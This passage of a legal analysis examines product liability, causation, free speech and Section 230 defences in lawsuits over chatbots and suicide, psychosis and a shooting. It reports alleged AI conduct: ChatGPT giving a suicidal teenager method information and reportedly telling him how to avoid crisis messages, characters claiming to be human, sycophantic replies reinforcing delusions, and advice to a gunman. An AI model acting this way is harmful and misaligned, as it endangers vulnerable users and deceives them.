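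Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would therefore not defeat his parents' claim if ChatGPT also made a real contribution to his death. The claim would fail if the jury concluded that he would have died in the same way, at about the same time, with a safe version of the product. If the jury finds that others were also at fault, it can divide responsibility between them and the company, which reduces what the company must pay.

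### Foreseeability

A company that contributed to a harm is normally responsible only for kinds of harm it could reasonably have expected. OpenAI had rules about suicide before Adam began confiding in ChatGPT, so it expected some users to raise the subject. It is less clear that OpenAI could have expected ChatGPT to give dangerous help to someone the chatbot had repeatedly directed to crisis services.

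In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If it learned this before April 2025, the failure the Raines allege was foreseeable. Otherwise, they would need other evidence that it was foreseeable, such as earlier test results or complaints. Dated internal documents could establish when OpenAI learned this.

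### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's independent act, so someone who had earlier wronged that person was not liable for the death. In California, a 1960 appeal decision, *Tate v. Canonica*, set out when a defendant could be liable. A negligent defendant was not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, but could be liable if the negligence had caused a mental condition that made the suicidal impulse uncontrollable. A defendant who had intended to cause serious distress could be liable without proof of such an impulse if that conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide.

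Courts have also made exceptions for hospitals, jails and others who have custody of someone at risk, because a duty to prevent suicide would mean little if the suicide itself ended liability. The same reasoning can apply to a product whose maker built safeguards specifically for suicidal users.

OpenAI could argue that Adam acted deliberately because he planned his death over months. The Raines could answer that ChatGPT helped with the planning and that suicide was the danger its safeguards were meant to prevent. Their answer is persuasive if they prove that OpenAI was at fault for the safeguards' failure. In October 2025 they changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which Ostrovsky (2025) reports could raise the damages. The change may help them less with the old suicide rule, because proving that OpenAI deliberately relaxed one of its own rules would not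 prove that it intended to distress Adam.

The dispute in Sewell's case was over whether Character.AI's maker owed him a legal duty. Under Florida law, a defendant is liable for another person's suicide only if it owed that person a duty, which it can take on by having custody and control of them. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app was enough. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that she had cited no authority for that argument. It let her negligence claim continue because Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it. The case settled before she had to prove causation.

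### What OpenAI answers, and what the family replies

OpenAI first argues that Adam was already ill, saying he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. His parents describe a hopeful student who was planning for medical school and declined after he began using ChatGPT more. Both descriptions could be true if Adam hid his distress. An earlier illness makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his suicidal thoughts, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT made them more dangerous. It also means that Adam belonged to a group OpenAI knew needed protection.

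The company cites the repeated referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked. His parents reply that ChatGPT always continued the conversation, sometimes giving him the information he wanted. The referrals can also help the family, since each one suggests that the system had detected a danger. Their timing matters because a hundred referrals in the autumn and none in April would look very different from a steady series up to the last night.

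OpenAI also says Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. According to *ChatGPT killed my son*, ChatGPT itself had told him how to avoid the crisis messages. If the logs confirm this, it is a strong reply, because a safeguard offers little protection when the chatbot tells a suicidal teenager how to get around it. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was "programmed to act", and accused the company of trying "to find fault in everyone else".

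That accusation refers partly to OpenAI's statement that Adam had told ChatGPT he had reached out to trusted people and been ignored. His words are evidence of how he felt, but an investigator would have to interview those people to establish what they did, and they may not have recognised a cry for help. If Adam believed that nobody had responded, a chatbot that presented itself as the one that understood him may have had more influence on him.

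### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy or mood, often with little sleep and racing thoughts. Either can begin before heavy chatbot use, so a transcript full of strange ideas does not show that the chatbot caused them. The popular term "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis.

Sycophantic chatbots may fuel delusions because they can agree with a strange belief at any hour and add details to it, while friends may question the belief or grow tired of it. The Decoder reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has warned about delusions fuelled by AI. His warning is a hypothesis for researchers to test rather than a measurement.

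A 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The illness returned after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. Her case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but investigators cannot separate the chatbot's effect from those of her poor sleep and medication changes.

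Lawsuits provide similar histories, but with less medical detail, and plaintiffs have a stronger interest in blaming the product. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Because he already had the disorder, his lawyers need to show that ChatGPT made an episode worse or longer, not that it caused the illness. Records of his sleep, medication and earlier episodes would help show this.

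Neither case reports nor lawsuits can show how common the problem is, because doctors publish unusual cases and lawyers choose those they think they can win. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used it each week at the time. But people with psychotic or bipolar disorders also use ChatGPT, so many of these users would show such signs even if it had no effect on their illness. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare the rate of new episodes among users with the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots, and check that the chatbot use began before the episodes.

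### Harm to other people

When a user hurts someone else, the company can also argue that the attacker's crime caused the harm. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given the gunman advice on the attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). She also alleges that the chatbot failed to flag his conversations (Claims Journal, 2026) and that its unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm (CyberScoop). In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's intentions and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It made a similar argument in December about a school shooting in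 Tumbler Ridge, Canada, contrasting itself with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). The argument is stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police than against a claim that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, because a company with no duty to report a customer can still be responsible for what its product does. Foreseeability would matter to both claims, so investigators would need to use the logs to determine whether the gunman's questions revealed a plan at the time or look suspicious only in hindsight.

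## Making a product liability claim: product, defect and warning

A family can prove that a chatbot contributed to a death and still lose the case, because companies do not have to pay for every harm that their products help to cause. In a product liability claim, the claimant has to establish four things:

1. The chatbot, or the part of it that did the damage, is a product.
2. It had a design defect, meaning a danger built into every copy, or it lacked a warning that it needed.
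3. The defendant made it, sold it or supplied a part of it.
4. The defect or the missing warning caused the injury.

Whether a chatbot is a product can decide much of the case, though this question isn't disputed for a car or a kettle. A judge who rules that the chatbot is a service will usually reject the strict liability claims before a jury hears anything about defects.

### Strict liability and negligence

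In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Adam Raine's parents claim design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

Under strict liability, the jury decides whether ChatGPT was defective, however carefully OpenAI tested it. A negligence claim is about whether OpenAI acted with reasonable care, so the jury considers what the company knew, how it tested ChatGPT and why it released the product when it did. Careful testing is a good defence to negligence, and evidence that the company ignored a warning from its own staff is very damaging.

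The family can also fall back on a negligence claim if the court decides the chatbot is not a product, because a company can provide a service carelessly too. For that claim, the family must show that the company owed a duty of care.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law developed around physical objects. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by legal scholars, that gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define "product". Courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a bad recipe would not usually make a cookbook a defective product, though poisonous ink would. One court rejected a product liability claim from a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

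When Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, the company relied on this history to argue that its app was a service. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on this argument in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157. Judge Anne Conway drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the ride-hailing company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any ideas it contained.

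Garcia's complaint objected to both the app's content and its design. The content she complained of included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within the app.

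The ruling is therefore narrower than a finding that chatbots are products. The law firm Winston & Strawn reads it the same way in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a similar approach to software, in which courts ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional component, safety mechanism or control system. A claimant can then proceed without persuading a judge that all software is a product. Chambers points out that this burdens even companies that eventually win, because they may have to hand over design records and internal tests long before trial.

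### What the Garcia order decided

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability and negligence | Continued | The app is a product within the limit above, and releasing it created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Negligence per se, which treats breaking certain statutes as carelessness | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity under a Florida statute |
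| Deceptive and unfair practices | Continued | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real, and Garcia alleged that Sewell believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | Sewell had allegedly supplied subscription fees and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present |

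Garcia's wrongful death claim also continued. The dismissal did not affect her case much, since the product and negligence claims covered the same death. But it shows how hard it is for parents to recover for their own distress under that tort when the harm happened on a child's phone.

Conway's order is a federal district court ruling, so it does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. She was applying Florida law, on which the Florida Supreme Court has the final say. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she made no findings about the facts.

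An appeal court's ruling would have carried more authority, but a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case then settled in January 2026, before a final judgment. Other judges may still find Conway's reasoning persuasive, and lawyers for both sides will keep citing it.

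### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary user would expect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, so a company cannot rely on an age limit that it knows children ignore. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience. Most people know that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but not how much its frame should bend in a high-speed crash.

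Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The comparison usually involves a safer alternative design that was feasible when the company supplied the product. In simplified form, the alternative wins if

(h₀ − h₁) × L > c + u

Here h₀ is the expected number of injuries under the existing design, h₁ is the number under the alternative, and L is the loss from each injury. c is the company's extra cost, and u is what users lose in usefulness, enjoyment or privacy.

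States combine the tests differently. In California, a claimant can use either one. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court held that claimants may offer evidence of a safer alternative design but don't have to prove there was one. Many other states require that proof. A claim over a chatbot could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another on the same evidence.

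### Four features under both tests

Conway did not have to apply either test in her order, and Garcia's case settled before a jury could. The table applies both tests to four features that families have criticised.

| Feature | Less safe than an ordinary user expects? | Safer alternative | What the alternative costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age check | Probably, if the store rates the app 12+ and it allows sexual role-play | Age estimation, followed by an identity check for borderline users | Privacy, and extra trouble for young adults |
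| Characters that deny being AI | Yes, if the user sincerely wants to know | A true answer given outside the character | A short break in the fiction |
| Persistent memory | Hard to say | Limits on bringing up intimate details, with an exception for safety notes | A companion that forgets things they wanted it to remember |
| Staying in role-play after a suicidal statement | Yes, if the statement is clear | Pausing the story to ask whether the user is speaking as themselves | Interrupted stories, and a second model reading the chat |

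The missing age check is the easiest feature to challenge. The alleged 12+ rating in Apple's store would have shaped what parents expected. A feasible alternative also existed when Sewell joined in April 2023, because Instagram had begun testing facial age estimation the year before. Such checks make mistakes, but a safer alternative does not have to be perfect. Garcia would still have had to show that a check would probably have kept a 14-year-old out.

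A character's false claim to be human has almost no value to a person who sincerely asks, so even modest evidence of harm should be enough to find the design defective. Causation is much harder to prove, because the user might have stayed just as attached after a true answer. The claimant would need evidence that this user believed the lie and acted on it.

Jurors would probably need experts and the risk-utility test, rather than the consumer-expectations test, to judge a companion's memory, because few people know from everyday experience how remembered details affect attachment. A complete ban on memory would do badly under that test, since users value memory and it can make an earlier suicidal disclosure available when the model writes a later reply. A narrow limit on how a companion uses intimate details is easier to defend. It would also address the San Francisco plaintiffs' allegation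 that ChatGPT "stockpiled intimate personal details" and used them to foster dependence.

A claim about role-play depends largely on what the user wrote. Hardly any parent would expect a character to continue a love scene after a teenager writes plainly that he wants to kill himself. Sewell's last messages were ambiguous, so his mother's lawyers would have needed to rely on his earlier, clearer messages and the app's failure to act on them.

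### A worked comparison

Suppose a role-play platform has a million users, and in one year 5,000 of them make a genuine suicidal statement during a story. At present, the character continues the story. The company could instead show a crisis-line card beside the story, pause the story and speak to the user directly, or end every story in which someone mentions death.

In this invented example, a serious injury or death counts as a loss of $5 million. An unnecessary interruption counts as a loss of $1 in spoiled enjoyment, and an unnecessary card as a loss of 10 cents. Pausing or ending the story prevents one serious injury for every 500 at-risk users the system detects, while showing the card prevents one for every 2,500.

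| Alternative | At-risk users detected | Injuries prevented | Harmless chats affected | Company's yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line card | 4,500 | 1.8 | 100,000 | $0.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Pause and ask | 4,500 | 9 | 100,000 | $0.6 million | $44.3 million |
| End every story that mentions death | 4,900 | 9.8 | 20 million | $0.3 million | $28.7 million |

All three alternatives do better than the existing design, and the pause does best. Ending every story would prevent slightly more injuries, but it would ruin almost 20 million more harmless chats, including murder mysteries and war stories. A claimant's lawyer should therefore propose the pause, which the company would find much harder to ridicule than ending every story.

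The result holds even if most of the assumptions change substantially. The pause costs $700,000 a year in total, so it is worthwhile if it prevents one serious injury every seven years. The benefit would disappear only if an unnecessary interruption cost each user about $444.

It is much more sensitive to the assumption that pausing helps. None of the companion chatbot trials described earlier measured whether it does. Some users might feel rejected when the character disappears, and if the pause hurt as many people as it helped, the existing design would be better. Under the California rule, the burden of proof would shift to the company once the claimant had proved causation, so uncertainty about the pause would count against the company. It would count against the family in a state that requires a claimant to prove a better alternative.

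Jurors do not have to put a price on a life, and many would dislike a company that did. Both sides can still use the calculation to identify the facts their experts need to establish.

### Separating a feature from its words

The limit in the Garcia order is hard to apply. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. If that were enough, the exception for ideas and expressions would never apply.

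The Lyft case does not solve this problem, because a notification can distract a driver whatever its wording. Sewell might have lived if the character had told him to wake his parents, even with the same app design, including the human mannerisms and the missing age check. The design and the words both contributed to the alleged harm, and the order gives later judges no method for deciding which of them a claim arises from.

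A workable test is whether the claimant can describe the defect, and how to fix it, without quoting the chatbot. A claim over a missing age check passes easily. One over the chatbot's memory mostly passes, because an engineer can change what the software stores and retrieves without choosing any particular reply. A complaint that a character said it was human fails the test, because the defect is a false sentence and the remedy is a rule against writing it. A claim that the chatbot failed to leave a role-play falls in between. A separate program that detects danger and pauses the story is a safety mechanism, but words trigger it, and the company has to decide which words count.

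Training makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a language model has no separate component for its opinions that an engineer could inspect. Sycophancy, for example, results from training, but users see it only as agreeable replies. A claimant might still be able to use the company's records to prove that it was a design choice. Chai's published method scored replies by how likely the user was to continue the conversation, and anyone can criticise that objective without referring to a particular reply. Records of what a company rewarded in training may therefore be more useful to a claimant than another transcript of shocking replies.

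Users also write many of the characters, so a platform can argue that someone else supplied the harmful words. Garcia alleged that custom characters rely primarily on Character.AI's own programming and training data. If the logs confirmed this, the character's author would have supplied little more than a starting point. As a separate defence, a platform can argue that the Constitution protects the replies as speech.

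### Failure to warn

A warning claim avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns what the company failed to tell people. The claimant must show that the company knew or should have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and that an adequate warning would have changed what happened. In California, strict liability covers risks that were known or knowable from the science of the time. In negligence, the claimant must also show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

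The defendants in Garcia's case argued that she had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology, using parental controls or reading warnings. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida knew of no authority that required her to describe such habits. Her statement that, if warned, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for more help was enough at that stage. At trial, the company could have questioned her about what she had done with other apps, and jurors would have decided whether to believe her.

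In failure-to-warn claims under Florida law, a person who did not read a product's warning usually cannot blame an injury on what the warning said, and a person who already knew the risk cannot argue that a warning would have made a difference. The first rule gives chatbot companies an incentive to put warnings in terms of service that almost nobody reads. A parent's best response is that a warning placed there was inadequate because the company could expect people to miss it.

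The warning also has to describe the danger, and Character.AI's notice that its characters are not real does not do this. For a product that children use, an adequate warning probably has to reach a parent before the child starts, for instance on the app store page. A message inside the chat reaches only the child, who may be least willing to listen when it matters.

In the ChatGPT cases, the date OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations matters as much to the failure-to-warn claim as it does to foreseeability. If the company knew before Adam died, his parents have a strong argument that it should have told users then.

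A warning does not necessarily excuse a bad design. Many courts expect a manufacturer to remove a danger when it can reasonably do so, and a user in a suicidal crisis is poorly placed to act on a warning. A company that could have paused the role-play should not escape liability merely because it warned of the risk.

### Founders

Garcia sued Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas personally as well as the company they founded. Shareholders and executives are not normally liable for a company's wrongs just because they own or run it, but they can be liable for wrongs they personally took part in. Garcia alleged that the two founders had personally coded and designed a substantial part of the model and directed the company's work.

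For the founders, the May 2025 order dealt mainly with whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. Garcia argued that they and the company were effectively the same. Under Florida law, she had to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this injured her. She alleged that they had formed it to get around Google's safety rules and had later left behind "a shell of a company".

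The founders had not filed sworn evidence against this theory, and Conway gave Garcia time to collect evidence for it. They could renew their objection after 90 days. Conway did not find them liable. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases, who have named Sam Altman as a defendant, will likewise need evidence of what he personally did.

### Google as an alleged component maker

The maker of a component can be liable for harm from a finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective. For example, a company that makes sound brakes is not liable for a badly designed car just because the car uses them, but it may be liable if its engineers helped design the braking system.

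Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI and had contributed intellectual property and technology. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without the specialised computing that Google Cloud provided from May 2023. Google denied that any of its proprietary parts had gone into Character.AI or that it had played a substantial part in the design. It said it had not made or distributed the app and had been only an investor and service provider.

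Conway rejected one version of Garcia's theory, reasoning that Google had not supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology that resembled LaMDA, Google's earlier chatbot model, and that Google had already made public. The claim continued because Garcia's allegations went further. To prove it, Garcia would have needed engineering records, such as ones showing that the founders had taken code or a trained model with them.

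On 2 August 2024, Character.AI's maker announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google also rehired the founders and several other key employees. The deal is weak evidence for the component claim. A claimant needs to show what Google supplied before the injury, but the deal came five months after Sewell's death, and the technology went from Character.AI to Google. The deal is better evidence of how close the companies were and how much Google valued the product.

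Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Conway found the allegations sufficient, partly because Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA before Google refused to release it in 2021. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that a judge could not, at that stage, consider what Google later did to correct those problems. The objection is a good one, since Google could have known that LaMDA was risky in 2021 without knowing that another company's chatbot was defective in 2023.

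These rules also matter to companies that rent their language models to companion apps. A supplier that offers the same model to every customer on standard terms would be hard to sue for an app's choice of character instructions. The risk grows if the supplier's engineers help build the companion, or if the model itself produces text that encourages self-harm in ordinary use.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

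California can put similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in this way as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP No. 5431. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and must prove what happened to its own relative. But one judge can decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and the families can use the same internal documents and experts.

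OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, opposed it. The Raines had sued more than two months before the families who asked for coordination, so they may have had more to lose from a delay. Murphy's order paused further challenges to the complaints and any motions about evidence until a trial judge took over. In cases where the two sides had already begun exchanging evidence, they still had to try to settle disagreements about it.

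The petition for coordination describes GPT-4o-era ChatGPT as a single defective product. Its alleged defects include persistent memory, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. In one of the cases, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Constant availability is the weakest of the alleged defects, because almost every website is always available and closing a chatbot at night could remove help from someone who needs it.

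The proceeding has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed in San Francisco on 14 October, that were expected to join it. Two of the new plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are recovering from what Tech Justice Law calls AI-induced psychosis. Their cases may test how American product law treats serious psychological injury when nobody has died. By 1 December the proceeding contained 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

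The February order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective. In its 1 December report, KQED treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. The judge in San Francisco may follow Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas but is not bound by it. The judge will also apply California law to a general-purpose assistant rather than a role-play platform.

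A federal court could decide whether ChatGPT is a product before the state courts do. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the separate lawsuit over the Soelberg and Adams deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, the Daily Journal reported. That reason does not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers, so claimants and companies there will have less room to dispute whether a chatbot is a product. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older chatbots generally remain under the previous rules, though a substantial update after that date may bring one under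 the new directive.

| Question | United States | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Unsettled, and may depend on the feature | Software is a product |
| What makes it defective? | Consumer expectations, risk-utility or both, depending on the state | It lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
| Is psychological harm enough? | Often difficult without physical injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
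| Who has to prove the defect? | Usually the claimant, with exceptions such as California's risk-utility rule | The claimant, but courts can presume a defect in some cases |

The directive would help someone in Hill's or Works's position, because a claimant with a diagnosed depressive or psychotic illness would not also need a physical injury. Heavy use or emotional dependence would probably not be enough without a recognised condition, and the claimant would still have to connect the illness to a defect.

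Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions. These rules could matter a great deal in chatbot cases, because the company usually holds the chat logs, the test results and the exact version of the model.

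Claimants will still face the question of whether words can make a product defective. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the meaning of "product" and gives the content of e-books as an example. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will probably compare its chatbot's replies to that advice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a columnist wrote the advice, while the software itself produces the replies. A European judge may therefore treat a dangerous reply as a failure in how the product works, which would give claimants more than the Garcia order did.

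## Answering the claim: free speech, platform immunity and terms of service

A company can argue that the law bars a claim even if its chatbot was defective and contributed to a death. Character.AI's maker relied mainly on free speech grounds. In the Raine case, OpenAI has invoked its terms of use and Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

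### The free speech argument

The First Amendment restricts what the government may do, and an award of damages by a court counts as government action. A chatbot company can therefore use it against a private claim, arguing as follows:

1. The chatbot's replies are speech.
2. Users have a right to receive that speech, and the company can assert the right for them.
3. Liability would punish the company for the content of the replies.
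4. The replies do not fall into an unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity.
5. The court must therefore dismiss the claim.

### Whether the replies are speech

The main objection to calling a chatbot's replies speech is that no person chose the message. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took this objection seriously in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, drawing on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett about software that moderates social media. If a platform's owner writes a rule to remove posts that take one side of an argument, the software carries out the owner's choice. But if the owner tells an AI model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that a person has chosen which views to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to Barrett's second example.

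Defenders of the company can reply that people chose the training data, the character instructions and which replies to reward. Readers also find ideas in the text whoever produced it. Eric Goldman's blog argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. This reply is convincing where readers' rights are at stake. A law that banned chatbots from criticising the government would restrict what people can read, even if no programmer had planned any particular criticism.

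Conway did not decide whether AI output is protected speech, though many accounts overstate her ruling. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but Courthouse News reported her as saying that large language models "are not speech". The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike in the ways that matter. Conway left the company free to try again with more evidence, and the case settled before it did.

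Conway's order adds to the confusion with a footnote saying that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights. As Goldman's blog points out, nobody had argued otherwise. The footnote does not limit the rights of the company or its users.

### Whether users have a right to receive the replies

Conway accepted that Character.AI's maker could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. The objection is that the user in this case was a boy whom the speech had allegedly harmed. Even Goldman, who thinks the order was wrong, is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive such messages.

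The company can argue that the case affects other users too. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the chatbots worked, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Such an order could change the stories of millions of adults. The argument is much weaker when the requested change is small and takes little from other users, such as pausing a role-play to ask whether a user is in danger.

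### Whether liability would punish content

A claim over a missing age check does not seem to punish any message, since the company could add the check without changing any replies. Goldman objects that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in the app without describing what the app does. The May 2025 post also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them.

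The Supreme Court rejected that last point the following month in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. The decision does not settle whether a state can require age checks for ordinary conversation, but it rules out the argument that such checks are always unconstitutional.

Goldman's broader objection is strongest against claims about tone. A rule that a companion must not sound lonely when a user leaves regulates what the chatbot says, even if lawyers call loneliness a design feature. A judge would have to ask whether the state has a good enough reason for such a rule.

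### Books, songs, games and suicide

Courts have usually rejected claims that a published work led someone to suicide or violence. They have given speech less protection when the speaker was helping or pressuring a particular person to act.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zamora v. CBS* (1979) | A teenager who had killed a neighbour blamed television violence | Claim dismissed |
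| *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) | A 14-year-old died after trying a dangerous practice described in a magazine | An appeal court overturned the jury's award because the article was not incitement |
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | A 19-year-old killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music | Claim dismissed |
| *Watters v. TSR* (1989) | A mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide | The trial judge relied on free speech, and an appeal court upheld the result under ordinary tort law |
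| *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) | A killer followed a murder manual, and its publisher conceded for the motion that it had intended to help criminals | Claim allowed to continue |
| *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) | A man urged strangers online to kill themselves | Minnesota could punish assisting a suicide but not merely advising or encouraging one |
| *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) | A teenager pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide | Conviction upheld |

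Osbourne could not know who was listening or answer a listener in despair. A companion chatbot writes to one person, often just after that person has described their state of mind, so its messages are more like the texts in *Carter*. But the defendants in *Carter* and *Melchert-Dinkel* wanted someone to die. A chatbot company usually faces a negligence claim, whereas the publisher in *Rice* lost its motion largely because it had conceded its intent.

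AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that if chatbot output is speech, most claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could prove incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Few families could meet that test, because no company is likely to have intended a suicide and suicide is not a crime in most states. But AEI's prediction may be too broad, because *Rice* and *Melchert-Dinkel* show that speech that gives practical help can lose protection without being incitement.

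The distinction between help and encouragement matters for the two best-known deaths. Sewell Setzer's last exchange was affectionate and ambiguous, so a free speech defence would have had some force against a claim based on those words. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son technical information about ways to die. If they prove this, its responses would be closer to the assistance that Minnesota could punish, but the parents would still have to overcome the lack of intent.

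### Other rulings on chatbots

The few other rulings on chatbots' words have mostly come from defamation cases. On 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's order, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about false statements ChatGPT had produced about a man. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on ordinary fault and damages principles. The court found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors counted against a finding of negligence.

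In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That case does not answer the question in *Garcia*. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes can defeat a defamation claim, because defamation depends on readers believing a statement of fact. The warning is a much weaker defense against a claim that the chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, because encouragement can influence someone who knows it comes from software.

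The lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting may produce a more relevant ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the victim's widow has told the federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. A judge could avoid the First Amendment question by deciding only whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

### The Section 230 argument

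Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly because courts had held services liable for posts they failed to remove after they had removed others. To use it, a chatbot company must establish three things:

1. It provides an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

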